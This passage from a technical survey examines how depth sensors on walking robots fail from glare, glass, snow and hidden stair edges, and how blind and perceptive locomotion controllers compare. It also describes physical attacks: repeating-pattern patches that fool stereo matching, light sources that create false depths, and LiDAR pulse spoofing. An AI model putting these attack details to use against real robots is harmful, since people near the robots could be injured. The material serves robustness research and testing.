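| 20% of pixels missing, in moving patches | 4.4% |

Damaging a tenth of the pixels did more harm than adding noise to all of them, so using a limit on the average error to rank the dangers would again give the wrong order. Tsai's measurements near shiny surfaces suggest that errors on this scale are realistic, since even mild glare produced false spikes in 9.4 percent of pixels.

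A learned attacker with the same limits could do at least this much damage, because it could copy the random errors. It is unknown how much smaller the errors could be and still do this damage if an attacker chose where and when they occurred.

A controller can fail even when the depth camera measures the scene correctly. Kirdwichai and colleagues put two cardboard pillars beside a 30 cm hurdle, without blocking the route or hiding the hurdle. Two earlier parkour controllers had cleared the plain hurdle on a real Go2 in five of five and four of five attempts. With the pillars in place, both failed all five attempts, steering away from the route and often hitting the pillars. The group's own controller, designed for unfamiliar images, succeeded every time. The pillars were not a sensor error, but anyone could set up such a scene without access to the robot's software.

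### Attacks on the depth sensor

Most physical attacks on depth sensing target road vehicles. Whether one would also work on a walking robot depends mainly on how the robot's sensor measures distance.

#### Networks that estimate depth from one picture

Some systems use a neural network to estimate distances from a single ordinary image. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) attacked such networks by projecting patterns of light onto an object. They tested each pattern on the real object and used the results to choose the next ones. The best patterns made parts of the object disappear from the estimated depth.

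This attack is unlikely to work in the same way on a stereo camera. A pattern projected onto a surface appears in both of the camera's images, which normally helps the camera match them. Many active stereo cameras, including the RealSense D435, contain an infrared projector for this purpose.

#### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

Stereo cameras have a different weakness. A repeating pattern offers several equally good matches between their two pictures. Suppose that the lenses are a distance B apart and a pattern repeats every w along the line between them. If the camera matches each stripe with its neighbour, a surface at distance z appears at

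z′ = z · B / (B − w)

If a stereo camera has a baseline of 5 cm and matches each stripe of a pattern that repeats every 1 cm with the next stripe on one side, the pattern looks 25 percent too far away. A camera 0.5 m above a striped mat would then place the floor there 12.5 cm too low. Matching with the next stripe on the other side would place it 8.3 cm too high. The height error is the same at every horizontal distance from the mat, so a height map that blends successive views would not average it out.

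In practice, matching software also uses the area around the pattern to choose between matches. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that a simple repeating patch hardly affected RAFT-Stereo, a modern stereo network, which estimated a distance of 7.1 m for a patch 7 m away. Vertical gaps between the repeated blocks raised the estimate to 12.7 m, and a grid of gaps raised it to 14.1 m.

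They then optimised the blocks and the gaps together, using a patch of 0.89 by 1.26 m. On street images, it made 55, 92 and 97 percent of the patch's pixels appear far away in the output of three stereo networks. Earlier attacks that the group adapted into patches reached only 2 to 8 percent.

The printed patches also disturbed the depth readings of a real RealSense D435i, which is closely related to the camera on many walking robots. This camera matches its images with a fixed algorithm instead of a neural network, so the weakness seems to come from stereo matching itself. Xing and colleagues report only depth images from this camera, without error figures, so it is unclear whether the effect is large enough to make a robot misplace a foot.

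Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, came to a similar view of what makes a patch effective. They optimised patches pixel by pixel against each of nine networks and tested them on the other eight, which gave 72 pairs. The patches transferred poorly in 85 to 100 percent of the pairs, depending on which stage of the matching they attacked. The group then searched about 44,000 combinations of simple features, such as shape, colour and repetition. The best patches had repeated blocks, many gaps and sharp texture, and they worked on networks they were not designed for. In tests that included a real ground vehicle, these patches still misled the depth estimate in low light, where the pixel-optimised patches had almost no effect.

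An attacker may therefore not need to know which matching software a robot uses. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* goes further and states that many attacks on the cameras of road vehicles transfer directly to four-legged robots. There are several reasons for caution:

- Xing and colleagues designed their patch for a distance of 5 m and found that simpler patterns worked poorly close to the camera. Wang and colleagues' controller ignores anything beyond 2 m.
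- A walking robot looks down at the floor from a steep angle, while the street tests used upright patches.
- An infrared projector adds random dots to the pattern, which could help the camera find the right match.

A false reading can do harm even when the camera's range is limited. If a camera 0.5 m above the floor reports a floor point 1 m away as being at the 2 m limit, the point appears to lie 50 cm below the floor. A mat also can't be switched on at a chosen moment, but an attacker could place it in front of a staircase, where the sparse attacker tended to attack.

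#### Light aimed at the camera

Light can create false obstacles as well. In *DoubleStar* (2022), Zhou, Yan and colleagues aimed two light sources at stereo cameras, which matched the wrong bright spots with each other and detected an object that was not there. The attack worked on two commercial cameras, the ZED and the RealSense D415, and created false depths up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day. The false depths made a real drone stop suddenly or drift off course, even though its software combined data from several sensors.

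The drone results are the strongest evidence that an attack on a stereo camera can change how a robot moves, but they do not show that fooling an active camera such as the D415 would have the same effect. A humanoid that stops in mid-stride may fall, while a drone can hover. However, the attacker has to keep the light on the humanoid's camera, which swings with every step.

#### LiDAR and time-of-flight cameras

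LiDARs and time-of-flight cameras measure how long their own light takes to return instead of comparing two pictures, so repeating patterns don't cause false matches. But an attacker can send them false light pulses. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, describes an attack that uses a light detector to synchronise the attacker's laser with the LiDAR, then varies the delay of the pulses to place false points. Because light travels to an object and back, a delay of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 cm, about the height of a stair.

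False points could also corrupt the map indirectly, by causing errors in the robot's position estimate. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false laser pulses to shift the estimated position of ground vehicles by more than 4.2 m in three common LiDAR localisation programs. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extended the attack to places with many distinctive features, where earlier attacks had not been tested.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues' G1 uses its LiDAR both to map the ground and to track its own position. If about 10 cm of that 4.2 m error built up between mapping a stair and stepping on it, the stair's edge would shift by one point on the robot's grid. This attack needs no access to the robot's software, but the attacker would have to hit a small sensor on a moving head with precisely timed pulses. The robot's inertial sensors might also limit the error.

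## Glass, shiny floors, snow and hidden stairs

Polished floors, glass and snow can cause false heights in a robot's map even without an attack. These errors can be far larger than those in learned attacks, and their form depends on the surface and how the sensor measures distance.

### How the sensors measure distance

Stereo cameras, even those that project infrared dots, leave holes in the depth image where they cannot match their two pictures. A wrong match gives the pixel a false distance, which engineers call a spike when the error is large.

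A time-of-flight camera lights the whole scene with infrared light whose brightness rises and falls f times a second. The returning light lags behind the outgoing light by an angle φ, which gives the distance

z = c · φ / (4π · f)

where c is the speed of light. The lag starts again from zero after a full cycle. At 60 million cycles a second, one cycle covers 2.5 m, so surfaces at 0.5 m and 3 m produce the same lag. Many cameras measure at two or more frequencies to tell them apart. Light that reaches a pixel by two routes, for example straight from the floor and also by way of a wall, is harder to separate. The blend usually makes the floor look too far away.

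A LiDAR sends out short pulses in narrow beams and times each echo to get the distance, z = c · t / 2. Concentrating the light in narrow beams makes it stand out better against sunlight. The strength of the echo from a matte surface is proportional to the share of light the surface reflects and falls with the square of the distance. A black mat that reflects 5 percent of the light at 1 m therefore returns as much light as a pale wall that reflects 50 percent at 3.2 m.

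All these sensors calculate a surface's position on the assumption that its light arrived in a straight line, and Miki and colleagues attribute the false readings on reflective surfaces to this assumption. A walking robot also views the floor at a shallow angle. A beam from a height of 0.5 m meets the floor 2 m ahead at only 14°. A matte floor scatters part of that light back to the sensor, while a polished floor reflects nearly all of the light away from it.

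### Shiny floors, mirrors and water

Suppose a floor is a perfect mirror, the sensor is 0.5 m above it, and the ceiling is 2.5 m high. A beam pointing 60° below horizontal hits the floor 0.29 m ahead, reflects up to the ceiling and returns by the same route. The sensor places the ceiling on the straight continuation of the beam, 1.73 m ahead of the robot and 2.5 m below the floor. A depth image then shows 3.46 m where the floor is 0.58 m away. A height map shows a deep pit 1.73 m ahead and has no data where the beam hit the floor. A stereo camera can produce the same pit, because both lenses pick up the ceiling's mirror image in the same place.

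*When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for mirrors in general. Depth sensors measure the distance light travels by way of the mirror, so a mirror on a wall can make the floor seem to continue behind it. The controller then receives false readings of flat floor where the wall stands.

Real floors are only partly mirror-like, so a depth image of one mixes correct distances, holes and false pits. This may explain why the metal floor appeared as a trench in ANYmal's map, although Miki and colleagues mention only large depth outliers and do not give the trench's depth. According to Tsai, polished floors mainly cause stray reflections for the D435, while glass lets its infrared pattern through and sunlight saturates its camera.

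Two versions of Tsai's study define its glare percentages differently. One describes the 45.2 percent measured in severe glare as missing pixels. The fuller version, *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026), defines the same number as the share of readings that disagreed with an independent reference. Software can detect a missing pixel, but a false distance may look like any other reading, so a test of a controller should include both.

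The fuller version also gives results for a wheeled robot that navigated through severe glare using the raw depth readings:

| Surface | Runs that reached the goal | Cells marked as obstacles that were really free |
|---|---|---|
| Polished epoxy floor under LED lamps | 14 of 40 | 38% |
| Glass wall or automatic door | 17 of 40 | 30% |
| Glossy tiles in window light | 9 of 58 | 49% |

A run could cross more than one of these surfaces. The robot collided with something in 14 of the 98 runs. Glare mostly created false obstacles and rarely erased real ones, since only 1.2 percent of the truly occupied cells appeared free. This robot's map left out everything less than 10 cm above the floor, so it could not show false pits. A walking robot's height map has to include steps down, so glare can add false pits to it as well as false walls.

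Still water reflects most light at a shallow angle and lets most of it through at a steep one. A puddle that reflects the open sky returns almost no light to the sensor, which leaves an empty patch in the map. A thin film of water on a matte floor may not change the measured height.

Better hardware removes some of these errors. Ziegltrum and colleagues used a D435f on their Go2, a version of the camera with an infrared filter that helped remove reflections of the laboratory lamps from the floor. Sunlight contains a lot of infrared light, so the filter should help less beside a window.

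Learned systems do not always discount false depths. Yin and colleagues collected 1,011 images of scenes with mirrors, glass, water and other reflective surfaces, 430 of them taken with a D435. They tested ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When the models had to judge whether moving in a given direction risked a collision, adding the depth image made their answers worse. These models do not control legs, but a walking network trained only on accurate depth cannot have learned to discount false distances either.

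### Glass

Most infrared light passes through clean glass, so a depth sensor usually measures the floor and walls behind a pane, and the controller receives data showing open floor. According to Boston Dynamics' *Put It in Context with Visual Foundation Models*, windows and glass doors can be "functionally invisible" to the company's quadruped, Spot. The company's *Hazard Avoidance*, a guide for programmers, describes how separate software can mark glass walls on the robot's map, because Spot's ordinary obstacle detection might miss them. MiR's *General safety precautions*, for a wheeled robot, includes glass walls among the things the robot cannot reliably detect. Emesent's *Limitations & Safety*, a guide to using Spot, lists glass among the environments to avoid.

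A depth camera can sometimes detect part of a glass pane. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) describes how glass appears to a time-of-flight camera on a 280 g drone. When the camera faced a pane almost squarely, the light that hit the glass at a right angle reflected straight back and produced a small bright speckle at the correct distance. The rest of the pane appeared as empty space because it reflected light away from the camera.

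They built a detector that looks for the speckle and uses an ultrasonic range finder to discard objects behind the glass. Sound reflects off glass, so the range finder measures the distance to the pane. With objects behind the pane, the detector found 80 percent of the speckles when the drone approached head-on, but only 41 percent at an angle of 5°.

A walking robot would have even more trouble finding the speckle, because the line at a right angle to an upright pane is horizontal and a camera for walking points down at the ground. Ziegltrum and colleagues tilted their camera down by 23°. At that tilt, the drone's time-of-flight camera, which has a vertical field of view of 44°, would cover angles from 1° to 45° below the horizontal, so the speckle would fall just outside the image.

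### Snow, black floors, sunlight and fog

| Condition | Sensors most affected | Cause | What the map contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh snow | Stereo cameras | The surface is too bright and uniform to match | An empty patch |
| Black floor or mat | Time-of-flight cameras | Too little light returns | An empty patch or noisy heights |
| Direct sunlight | Time-of-flight cameras and active stereo cameras | Sunlight drowns out the sensor's own infrared light | Empty patches and spikes |
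| Fog, dust or smoke | LiDARs and time-of-flight cameras | Droplets and particles return light before the ground does | False obstacles close to the robot |

Miki and colleagues found that snow caused two kinds of error. Sometimes their stereo cameras returned no depth readings from it, so the map stayed empty. In other cases the sensors measured the top of the snow, but the robot's legs sank below it.

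The mapping software fills gaps in the height map before passing it to the network. Miki and colleagues' software gives each unknown height a random value. Other programs copy a neighbouring height or insert zero, which makes missing data look like flat floor. The same sensor fault can therefore make two robots with different mapping software behave differently.

Fog does limited harm to ground readings because walking robots only need to measure a few metres. In fog with a visibility of 10 m, about 30 percent of a beam's light would survive the trip to ground 2 m away and back. False echoes from droplets near the sensor are probably a bigger problem than this loss of light. Clearpath Robotics warns that bad weather may obscure the LiDAR data that its wheeled outdoor robots use to avoid obstacles.

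Shadowy areas may also be too dark for Spot to detect obstacles, even in a well-lit place, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* (2019). The company's *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) describes partial sensor faults as a separate hazard. Outside the robot's environmental limits, the sensors may perform worse without failing completely, which can delay the detection of obstacles. The manual adds that poor perception may cause irregular and possibly fast movements in directions other than the direction of travel.

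### Correct distances, wrong ground

Some failures occur even when the sensor measures every distance correctly. A height map stores one height per cell, so a branch hanging 80 cm above a clear path appears in the map as a wall 80 cm high. Miki and colleagues found that tree branches and low ceilings appeared in their maps as tall obstacles. A depth image keeps the branch and the ground below it in separate pixels, so controllers that use depth images directly do not have this problem.

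Grass causes the opposite mistake. The sensor measures the tops of the blades, so the map shows solid ground at that height. If the grass is 20 cm tall, the controller may lift a foot as if for a step, and the foot then sinks 20 cm further than planned. Boston Dynamics gives a similar example for Spot, where a wheeled cart has the shape of a stable platform but rolls away when the robot steps on it.

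After a foot slips, drift in the robot's estimate of its position can also put correctly measured ground in the wrong cells of the map. Miki and colleagues saw this on slippery ground and on ground that gave way.

### Stairs hidden behind an edge

A robot approaching a staircase from above cannot see the first steps down. Suppose that its sensor is at height H and a horizontal distance d from the edge. The line of sight that just clears the edge drops by H over the distance d. It continues at the same slope, so it reaches a floor that is lower by h at a distance of

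h · d / H

beyond the edge. Everything nearer than that is hidden. For H = 0.5 m, d = 1 m and a step of 17 cm, the hidden strip is 34 cm wide. The stairs that Miki and colleagues used in an obstacle course had 17 cm risers and treads 29 cm deep, so the first tread would be completely out of sight.

The rest of that staircase would also be hidden. At 1 m from the edge, the stairs drop more steeply (59 cm per metre) than the line of sight (50 cm per metre), so the line of sight passes above every tread. For a tread of depth t, the first tread comes into view only when d is less than H · t / h, which is 85 cm here. A robot walking at 1 m/s then has 0.85 s, or about 43 control steps, before its sensor reaches the edge.

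| Distance from sensor to edge | Hidden strip | Visible part of the first tread |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 34 cm | none |
| 0.85 m | 29 cm | none |
| 0.6 m | 20 cm | 9 cm |
| 0.4 m | 14 cm | 15 cm |

Moving closer does not reveal the whole tread, because the camera's view also has a lower limit. A D435 covers about 58° from top to bottom. If it points 23° downwards, its image ends 52° below the horizontal, and the edge leaves the image when it is 39 cm away. The 13 cm of tread closest to the riser never appears while the body is level. A second camera pointing further down would cover this strip.

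Mounting the sensor higher helps a great deal. A humanoid's sensor 1.2 m above the floor would begin to see the first tread from about 2 m away. A low sensor is also a problem when the robot climbs. From the floor in front of the same staircase, a sensor at 0.5 m cannot see the top of the third step, which is 51 cm high. Miki and colleagues found such hidden areas especially troublesome during uphill walking.

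The danger depends on how the software fills in the hidden strip. If it copies the height of the upper floor, the controller receives a map in which the flat floor extends 34 cm past the edge. Miki and colleagues warn that their own controller has this weakness. In front of a narrow cliff or a stepping stone, the map does not contain enough information and the controller acts as if the surface continues, so the robot might step off and fall. They suggest training the network to recognise that an edge can hide a drop, or having the robot probe uncertain ground with a foot.

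Manufacturers also warn that their robots may not detect drops. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* says that Spot cannot detect cliff edges and may walk off any that the operator has not blocked, and it recommends guardrails or safety netting. Clearpath Robotics says that its navigation software does not detect stairs, cliffs or edges. MiR lists descending staircases, loading docks and open pits among the hazards that its robot cannot reliably detect. The software is partly responsible, because a map that records only things that stick up will not show a drop as an obstacle, even when the sensor can see it.

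### What happened to ANYmal

Miki and colleagues' 2022 paper is a useful record of these failures because they encountered many of them with one controller. They used stereo cameras in some deployments and LiDARs in others, without retraining the network. The trench on the metal floor and the empty map on snow came from the stereo cameras, while the examples with branches, soft vegetation, drift and hidden ground came from LiDAR runs.

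The robot did not fall in any of these deployments, which included a 2.2 km mountain hike where overhanging vegetation sometimes badly distorted the map. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, four robots covered more than 1,700 m in tunnels, urban spaces and caves with dust, fog, water and smoke, also without a fall.

The group then staged some of the failures indoors:

| Trial | What the sensors showed | What the robot did |
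|---|---|---|
| Block of soft foam | A solid step | Prepared to step on it, sank in, and corrected its estimate of the height downwards |
| Block of clear acrylic plates | Roughly flat ground | Walked on as if the floor were flat, hit the block, and raised its steps |
| Stairs with the sensors covered | Random heights | Bumped into the first riser, then climbed; landed hard on its front feet on the way down |
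| Raised slippery platform | A map that became unstable as the feet slid | Stepped faster and kept its balance |

In the foam trial, the network's height estimate stayed corrected after the foot left the foam, because the network has a memory. In all four trials, the robot detected the error only through contact. That was enough for low steps, but a robot that detects a cliff only by stepping over it cannot correct the error in time, so the warning about hidden edges is consistent with the clean record.

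The paper does not give success rates for the four trials, so they show what the controller could do but not how often it succeeded. The same controller later failed on Shi and colleagues' wet whiteboard and soft mattress, although both resemble surfaces it had handled in the 2022 trials. Differences in friction or softness could explain the failures, but nobody has compared the surfaces directly.

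### Reproducing the failures

Many training simulators read the heights around the robot straight from the terrain model instead of through a simulated sensor, so the controller can receive the height of a stair hidden behind an edge. The simplest fix is to trace rays from the simulated sensor and build the map only from the points they reach.

For glass, grass, foam and snow, the simulator should also keep one version of the scene for the sensors and another for the feet. A transparent step exists only in the version for the feet, while grass is taller in the version for the sensors. Miki and colleagues did something similar in training by adding an offset to all the heights sampled from certain areas of the terrain.

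| Failure | In simulation | In a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny floor | Replace patches with the depth of the mirror image, plus holes and spikes | A polished metal sheet or mirror tiles, with lamps and objects above |
| Glass | Leave it out of the sensors' scene | A block or upright sheet of clear acrylic |
| Snow or black surfaces | Delete connected patches | Plain white boards under bright light; black felt |
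| Sunlight | Delete patches and add spikes | A halogen lamp, which emits much more infrared light than an LED |
| Fog | Add false points near the sensor and weaken distant returns | A fog machine |
| Overhang | Build the map from traced rays, with a branch in the scene | A branch or a sheet of cardboard on a string |
| Soft ground | Raise the sensors' surface above the contact surface | Foam blocks or a mattress |
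| Drift after a slip | Lower the friction and run the robot's own state estimator | A wet or soapy board |
| Hidden stairs | Trace rays from the sensor's true position | A platform 17 cm high with crash mats below |

In laboratory trials, the robot should be attached to a slack safety rope that stops a fall just before the robot hits the ground. Engineers should also record the raw depth data, because the same sheet of metal can look quite different under another lamp, and recorded faults can later be pasted into simulated images. Researchers have also disturbed a Go2's camera by holding a mirror and a flashlight in front of it.

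Failures on hidden stairs are among the easiest to simulate, because they depend only on geometry. Miki and colleagues found, however, that risers made from a simulated height grid sloped slightly. Their network learned to exploit the slope, which real stairs did not have, so they built the training stairs from boxes instead.

Glare is much harder to simulate because ray-traced depth images contain no stray reflections, projected dot pattern or overexposed pixels. Ziegltrum and colleagues add random patches, typically a few pixels wide, to their simulated images, set some object edges to the minimum distance, and blur the result. These steps imitate the ordinary faults of a D435f camera, but in an image of 160 by 120 pixels, such small patches don't resemble a window's reflection across a floor.

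The movement of the error is also difficult to reproduce. Tsai points out that real objects stay in place when the camera moves, while false depths from reflections drift with the viewpoint. Noise that changes completely in every image is too easy to average out, and a false pit fixed to the floor doesn't drift with the viewpoint. Calculating the mirror image for each camera position gives a better approximation, at least for a flat floor and a few large objects.

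Simulators usually treat the ground as rigid, so raising the surface that the sensors measure reproduces the false height of soft ground such as foam, but not the way it deforms and pushes back. Many simulations also leave out drift in the robot's position estimate, because the program supplies the true position. Randomly shifting the map is a simple substitute, but the shifts don't depend on the slip that causes real drift.

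### Natural failures and worst-case attacks

Natural depth failures are often much larger than the errors in a worst-case attack. Zhang, Cao and colleagues' attacker on the G1 could shift a height by 2.5 cm and scale it by 20 percent, while a ceiling reflected in the floor can look like a pit 2.5 m deep. Natural failures also last longer. A robot that walks at 1 m/s across 3 m of shiny floor may receive false heights for 150 control steps in a row, whereas that attacker chose only a few steps to attack.

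However, a shiny floor does not adapt to the robot's stride, so the sensor errors it causes coincide with the worst moment only by chance. Natural errors can still depend on the terrain.

Sensor errors can coincide with difficult footing. Wet tiles reflect light and are slippery. Snow on stairs hides the shape of the steps, lets the legs sink in and makes the feet slide, which adds drift to the map. A stair edge hides the strip behind it, where the next foot has to land. Tests miss these combinations if they pair false depth data with ordinary flat ground or draw sensor faults and terrain independently at random.

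Passing a test with ordinary sensor errors is little evidence that a controller will withstand an adversarial attack, and vice versa. ANYmal's controller walked over a floor that its map showed as a trench, but it fell in Shi and colleagues' attack, which did not alter the map. A worst-case search also doesn't measure how often a robot falls on wet tiles, which requires walking it over them many times.

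## Comparing blind and perceptive controllers

Glass, glare and hidden stairs cannot mislead a blind controller, but it also cannot anticipate obstacles. Whether a blind or a perceptive controller fails less often depends on the ground, the sensors and the training, and each type has done better in some published comparisons.

### A fair test

Many comparisons of blind and perceptive controllers change more than the sensing. *A Hybrid Autoencoder for Robust Heightmap Generation* reports 70.1 percent fewer falls for a humanoid controller with a height map than for a blind one, but the two controllers' rewards also differed, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the map.

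A fair comparison uses the same robot, motor gains, rewards and body readings for the blind and perceptive controllers. It also trains both on the same terrain, because a blind controller trained on flat ground has had little practice at recovering from a trip. In *No More Blind Spots*, Gadde, Dugar and colleagues (2025) tested two blind controllers on a simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot. One was an existing controller trained on fairly flat ground. They trained the other on the same stairs, ridges and blocks as their perceptive controller, which makes it the better baseline.

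It is hard to train blind and perceptive controllers equally well, because terrain data can slow learning. In *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* (2025), a controller that received all 800 heights in its terrain map learned slowly and performed worst of four controllers, one of which was blind. Controllers that received a compressed version of the map did better. A perceptive controller that loses to a blind one may therefore need a different network or more training, and giving both the same number of training steps does not ensure a fair comparison. It is better to train each until its score stops rising, repeat this with several random seeds, and publish the training time.

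The test ground should include terrain that a blind robot can cross and terrain that it cannot. *CAP* treats stairs as crossable without sight, and platforms, gaps and hurdles as requiring it. The dividing line depends on the robot and its training, so engineers should find it by running the blind controller over steps and gaps of increasing size and recording where it starts to fail.

Both controllers then walk on both kinds of terrain, with clean and with corrupted sensing. Either controller can receive a false tilt reading, so both should be tested with the same errors in their body readings. Only the perceptive controller can receive false terrain data, but the blind controller still has to repeat the trials with corrupted sensing if whatever disturbs the sensors also changes the ground, as a wet floor does.

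Testers should count falls, stops and collisions separately and record the speed, rather than report only a success rate. A robot that stops in front of a step and a robot that falls off it both fail the trial, but the fall may break the robot. The success rate also depends on the length of the course. A controller that clears each obstacle 95 percent of the time completes a course of eight obstacles only 66 percent of the time.

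### What sight buys

Miki and colleagues compared their ANYmal controller with a blind one that some of the same researchers had published in 2020. They placed wooden steps between 12 and 36.5 cm high in front of the real robot and made ten attempts at each height. An attempt succeeded if the robot got over the step within five seconds.

The blind controller began to fail at 20 cm, where the front legs often got stuck on the step. Even when they got up, the hind legs often failed to follow. The perceptive controller was reliable up to 30.5 cm. It raised the robot's legs before they touched the step and leaned the body forward so that the hind legs could swing over. When it failed, the robot usually walked around the step instead of falling, and above 32 cm it hesitated to go forward. The test therefore measures how well the robot climbs more than how often it falls.

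The perceptive controller was also faster. It walked at 1.2 m/s on flat ground, compared with 0.6 m/s for the blind one, and turned at 3 rad/s, compared with 0.6 rad/s. A 20 cm step hardly slowed it, while the blind controller struggled to get over it. On a course with platforms, stairs and a pile of blocks, the blind robot kept getting stuck, and the researchers had to lift and push it.

The two controllers differed even on flat ground, where there are no obstacles to anticipate. A blind controller may walk cautiously because it could meet a step at any moment. But the blind controller in this test was also an older design, was trained separately, and received only a walking direction, not a target speed. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these factors.

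A better-matched comparison suggests that perception does help on steps. In *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain*, van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei (2023) trained a blind and a perceptive controller for a simulated Cassie on the same terrain and ran each test 100 times. The perceptive controller reliably crossed steps of up to 30 cm, while the blind one began to fail at 20 cm. These heights are almost the same as those for the four-legged ANYmal, although Cassie has two legs.

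Going down flights of ten stairs, the perceptive Cassie succeeded nearly every time with steps of up to 16 cm, while the blind one began to fail at 12 cm. The perceptive controller used less torque on every terrain and walked faster on all of them except stairs, where it slowed down and veered slightly off course. Van Marum and colleagues suspect that the veering helped, because a diagonal path makes each stair effectively deeper.

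Gadde and colleagues found a similar pattern. On their hardest blocks, up to 50 cm high, foot or leg collisions ended as many as 60 percent of runs with a blind controller. With the perceptive controller, the figure stayed below 20 percent on all terrains. The blind controller trained on rough ground used the most energy, because it lifted the robot's feet high at every step in case there was an obstacle. Perception can therefore save energy even on ground that both controllers can cross.

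Whether a step is high depends on the robot. In *Perceptive Locomotion with Controllable Pace and Natural Gait Transitions Over Uneven Terrains* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a 9 cm platform stopped a simulated Unitree A1 that had no terrain data and whose body was only about 25 cm above the ground. With a height map, the robot stepped onto the platform.

### Where the blind controller won

van Marum and colleagues also made Cassie walk towards a trench 50 cm deep and varied its width. This time the blind controller did better. The perceptive controller did not avoid the trench but tried to step into it. Their explanation is that the training terrain contained nothing dangerous, so the controller never learned that some low ground is a bad place for a foot. (The caption of the paper's plot credits the perceptive controller in all the tests, but the text describes the trench failure in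 detail and is probably right.) The height data in this test had only ordinary noise, so the fault lay mainly in what the controller had learned to do with the data.

Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *VB-Com*. They built a system that switches between a blind and a perceptive humanoid controller, and also tested each controller alone. Both were trained with the same rewards. In each simulated run, the robot had eight goals to reach, each by crossing a gap or a hurdle or avoiding a tall obstacle. The researchers corrupted the height map with random noise, false patches and vertical shifts, up to the point where it held no useful information.

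| Controller | Height map | Goals reached | Runs that failed | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptive | Clean | 73.6% | 42% | 1.4% |
| Perceptive | 30% corrupted | 72.8% | 43% | 2.5% |
| Perceptive | 70% corrupted | 55.4% | 67% | 6.1% |
| Perceptive | Fully corrupted | 48.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| Perceptive, trained on corrupted maps | Fully corrupted | 80.5% | 32% | 3.5% |
| Blind | None | 83.8% | 33% | 2.6% |

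The perceptive controller did worse than the blind one with a fully corrupted map, and it also reached fewer goals than the blind one with a clean map. Ren and colleagues suspect that the map's short range was the cause. The map ended 0.85 m ahead of the robot, and the gaps were up to 0.8 m wide. The far side of a 0.8 m gap therefore appeared on the map only when the robot was within 5 cm of the near edge. At the controller's average speed of 0.73 m/s, the robot had 0.07 s, or three to four control steps, before it reached the edge. With a map that extended 2 m ahead, it would have had about 1.6 s.

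The short range explains why the map helped so little at the gaps, but not why the perceptive controller did worse than one with no map. Ren and colleagues describe how their blind controller had learned to take a long recovery step after a foot missed the ground. The perceptive controller likely had less practice at recovering, because a controller trained on mostly accurate maps misses the ground less often. Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

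Their result also shows why engineers should measure which terrain needs sight. If the gaps, hurdles and obstacles contributed equally to the average, the blind controller must have reached at least half of its goals on the gaps, because perfect scores on the other two and zero on the gaps would average only 67 percent. *CAP* classes gaps as terrain that needs sight, and its blind controller did poorly on platforms, gaps and hurdles combined. The two studies used different gaps and different training, so both results can be right.

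The perceptive controller with a clean map touched obstacles about half as often as the blind one. In a building with people and furniture, collisions might matter more than the number of goals reached.

### What corrupted terrain data costs

The loss from bad terrain data varies widely among perceptive controllers. *CAP* tested its own controller and two earlier designs on a simulated Unitree G1, all trained with the same kinds of corrupted depth images. The corruption in the test was heavy but left some useful information in the images. The table shows the share of successful runs:

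| Controller | Stairs, clean | Stairs, corrupted | Gaps, clean | Gaps, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking | 92.3% | 70.0% | 96.3% | 1.7% |
| PIE | 98.7% | 95.7% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| *CAP* | 99.3% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% |

Hiking crossed gaps almost as reliably as the others with clean images, but almost never with corrupted ones. Training on corrupted images was therefore not enough to make a controller tolerate them. Unlike Hiking, PIE and *CAP* also learn to reconstruct the terrain from their sensor data.

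The kind of error also matters. In *Learning Perceptual Locomotion on Uneven Terrains using Sparse Visual Observations* (Acero, Yuan and Li, 2021), a simulated ANYmal climbed stairs using only 11 distance readings and no memory. Although it had trained without noise, it succeeded in all 60 runs with random errors of 7 cm. Its success rate fell to 73 percent at 11 cm and 52 percent at 15 cm. But when Acero and colleagues held one of the seven readings closest to the robot at its minimum value, the controller failed on every terrain. They attribute this to its lack of memory, since it could not use earlier readings to make up for the stuck one. They did not run a blind controller for comparison.

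Tan and colleagues raised the noise in the body readings and the height map together, to 25 times the normal level. At ten times the normal level, the noise had a standard deviation of 5.7° in tilt and 5 cm in height. The error in following the commanded speed was then 0.12 m/s, hardly more than the 0.10 m/s at normal noise, and it rose to 0.37 m/s at 25 times. Differences of a few hundredths may be chance, since the error was larger at five times the normal noise (0.16 m/s) than at ten times. They ran this test only on flat ground, where the robot doesn't need a map, so we can infer little from it about what false terrain data would do on stairs.

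Zhang, Klemm and colleagues tested their perceptive controller on more difficult terrain with a simulated ANYmal. They deleted depth points or replaced them with random ones, at rates higher than those used in training. The success rate did not fall and sometimes rose slightly. They suggest that the controller walks more cautiously because having fewer usable points makes more of the map highly uncertain.

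With the upper front camera switched off, the robot still did well on most terrains but struggled on those with high obstacles to climb. The software can fill in scattered missing points from good readings nearby, but it cannot recover a whole viewing angle that no camera has measured. A blind controller would probably not climb such obstacles either, so losing the camera does not necessarily make the perceptive controller the worse choice.

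Gaps in the map can still stop a controller that has not trained with them. In simulation, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues also gave a controller a conventional height map, with no sensor noise and with the robot's exact position. The robot failed to climb onto a box because the box hid part of the terrain and left values missing from the map.

### The break-even point

Whether sight is worth having overall depends on how often it fails. Let c be the perceptive controller's success rate with clean sensing, d its rate with corrupted sensing, b the blind controller's rate, and q the share of trials in which sensing is corrupted. The perceptive controller succeeds more often if

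(1 − q) · c + q · d > b

If c is larger than both b and d, this is the same as

q < (c − b) / (c − d)

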